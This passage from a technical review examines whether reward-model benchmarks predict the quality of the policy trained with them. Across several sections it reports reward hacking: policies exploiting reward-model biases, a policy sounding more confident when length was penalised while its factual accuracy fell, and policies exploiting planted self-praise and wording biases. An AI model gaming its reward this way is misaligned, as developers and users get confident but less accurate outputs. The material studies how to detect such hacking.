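| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
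|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Three weak ones built the same way | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Two built from Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that were bad enough to spoil training, but it didn't help distinguish among those scoring above about 50. Among the nine reward models in the first row, the one with the lowest benchmark score produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest (60.2 against 59.8).

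The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking responses, but they barely improved the policy in training. One of them had the same training data and settings as two of the Tulu-based models. It scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, while the other two scored 60.0 and 59.1, but the policy trained with it reached only 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for theirs. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B both descend from the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was evidently enough to cause the weaker result. The gap remained when the researchers weakened the penalty for drifting.

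RewardBench 2 concludes that developers should copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and use it to train one from the same model family as their policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself. It finds the same pattern with RM-Bench, the original RewardBench and other benchmarks. But all the policies in the experiment started from Tulu, so the experiment doesn't show whether the Llama-based reward models would have worked well with a Llama policy. The paper also reports each policy at its best point during training, which hides any later decline, including one caused by the policy learning to exploit its reward model.

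### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) measured policy quality with human votes. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has 16,038 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users had voted on, and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses each.

Nine leading reward models each scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, a reward model's top-scoring response became the chosen one, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. A separate copy of Llama was then trained on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a policy to fit a fixed set of preference pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the resulting policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes.

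Accuracy on the human preference pairs was the best predictor of these votes, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. Four of the nine policies ended up slightly below the untrained Llama, though within the margin of error. The reward models for these four included Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and Nemotron-340B-Reward, which had two of the best averages on RM-Bench in 2024.

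With only nine policies, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared many measures and emphasized the best one, which tends to exaggerate its value. Chatbot Arena users supplied both the benchmark's preference pairs and the final votes, so a shared taste for a certain style would raise the correlation. When the researchers adjusted the votes for style, the correlations for the preference pairs fell slightly, while those for the checkable answers stayed the same.

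DPO is also an easier case than PPO, because each reward model scored responses from the original Llama only once and never scored new responses from the policy as it trained. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms may need reward models with different qualities.

Their 32-response sets do test selection pressure. For each reward model, they plotted how often its highest-scoring response was correct as the number of responses rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many of the curves eventually fell, so these reward models chose worse answers when they had more to choose from, which a test on isolated pairs can't show.

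They also found that a reward model's results in its weakest categories often predicted the votes better than its average did. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any one area during training. That would be a reason to report a behavioral test's worst results along with the mean, although nine policies are too few to be sure.

### RM-Bench and the policy's style

Liu and colleagues checked a behavioral test, RM-Bench, against four policies trained with PPO. Each policy was trained with a different reward model, and each reward model was trained on 60,000 examples from a different preference dataset. They measured how far each policy's score on a chat benchmark fell after a correction for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for the policies whose reward models did better on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. A reward model that is less influenced by elaborate style thus seems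 to produce a policy that relies on it less, though four policies are too few to establish this.

For math, code and safety tasks, RM-Bench scores had a correlation of 0.55 with policy performance (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 for RewardBench (p = 0.51). These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each of four policies on three kinds of task. The points aren't independent, because one good policy can do well on all three tasks, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Liu and colleagues also used hard accuracy for math and safety but normal accuracy for code. Their reason is that code responses mostly share one style, but choosing the measure by task could still have made the correlation look stronger.

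### Two judges with the same accuracy

By 2026, several groups had looked for something that predicts the trained policy's quality better than the reward model's accuracy does. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score did not necessarily lead to a better policy. It also reports that a reward model with 7 billion parameters pushed the policy towards longer responses, while one with 72 billion kept the length stable.

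*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two judges that write out their reasoning before choosing a response. The judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within a percentage point of each other on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The researchers then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

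The judges differed in how often they chose the right response for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because it had bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasoning with a reference explanation. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasoning, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. Across all the policies they trained, ordinary accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. A score that counted a correct verdict only if its reasoning was sound correlated with policy quality at 0.92 to 0.96.

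Most of that contrast comes from the one policy that collapsed. The paper lists full results for six others, and among these the correlations work out at about 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a reasonable guide for those six, but it did not predict the collapse, which is the failure a developer would most want to foresee. Checking the reasoning did give a warning, but in only one case, and Gemini both wrote the reference explanations and applied them.

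### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A developer who finds a length bias will usually try to remove it and then rerun the length test. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama policy with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for every token. They did four runs at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
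|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Judged only on length, the penalty would have counted as a success. Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as the policy earning reward by sounding sure once it could no longer earn it by writing more. The penalty clearly caused the large drop in factual accuracy. The rise in confidence is small, so it may not be the main reason for the drop.

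They also prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or makes the policy worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. The proof holds the reward model and test set fixed and varies only the starting policy. For example, suppose a corrected reward model still favors a confident tone. A policy that already sounds confident has little to gain from this, while a policy that often hedges can raise its reward by dropping the hedges. The test score is the same in both cases because neither policy's responses are in the test set.

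A published method for removing length bias had this kind of hidden failure. It cut the average correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037 across a full set of responses. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models favored shorter responses after the correction. In three of the four, the link between length and score was stronger than before. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing such biases and found none that measured enough features of the policy's responses to rule out a shift from one bias to another.

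### Failing a test and passing one

Results from RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench support using tests to reject reward models, as does Shen and colleagues' comparison of two policies.

A failed test is only a warning, because a policy may never learn to exploit the weakness. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted one known bias at a time in the judging and trained policies on two datasets. The policies learned to exploit biases towards certain wording and towards self-praise on both datasets. They did not exploit a bias towards a certain tone on one dataset, or a bias towards a certain format on the other. A policy that exploited the self-praise bias scored 36.1 on medical questions, compared with 47.4 for a policy trained without a planted bias.

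Passing a test is much weaker evidence than failing one, since a test covers only the features that someone thought to vary. Reading random responses is an inefficient way to find the others. A tester who reads 300 responses and sees no invented citations can rule out only rates above about 1%, and in the best-of-64 example a 1% rate led to flawed responses on 47% of prompts. The tester would have to read about 19,000 responses to be similarly sure that best-of-64 would return a flawed one on fewer than 1% of prompts.

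Reading the best-of-64 *winners* is far quicker. If the flaw reaches users on 47% of prompts, a tester would probably see it in the first few. Vamvas and Sennrich's results on translation also favor testing on text the system would produce. Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N or a short round of reinforcement learning with at least two different starting policies, then measuring the responses' length, confidence and sycophancy as well as their quality. This can still miss a change in a feature that nobody measures.

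*BiasReducer* uses a similar design. It trains two policies from the same starting point, one with the original reward model and one with the corrected version, and keeps everything else the same. Claude Sonnet 5 then rates the quality of their responses to 100 new prompts and separately checks for needless length, unsupported confidence and sycophancy. Because the evaluator is an LLM, it could overlook the same flaws as the reward model.
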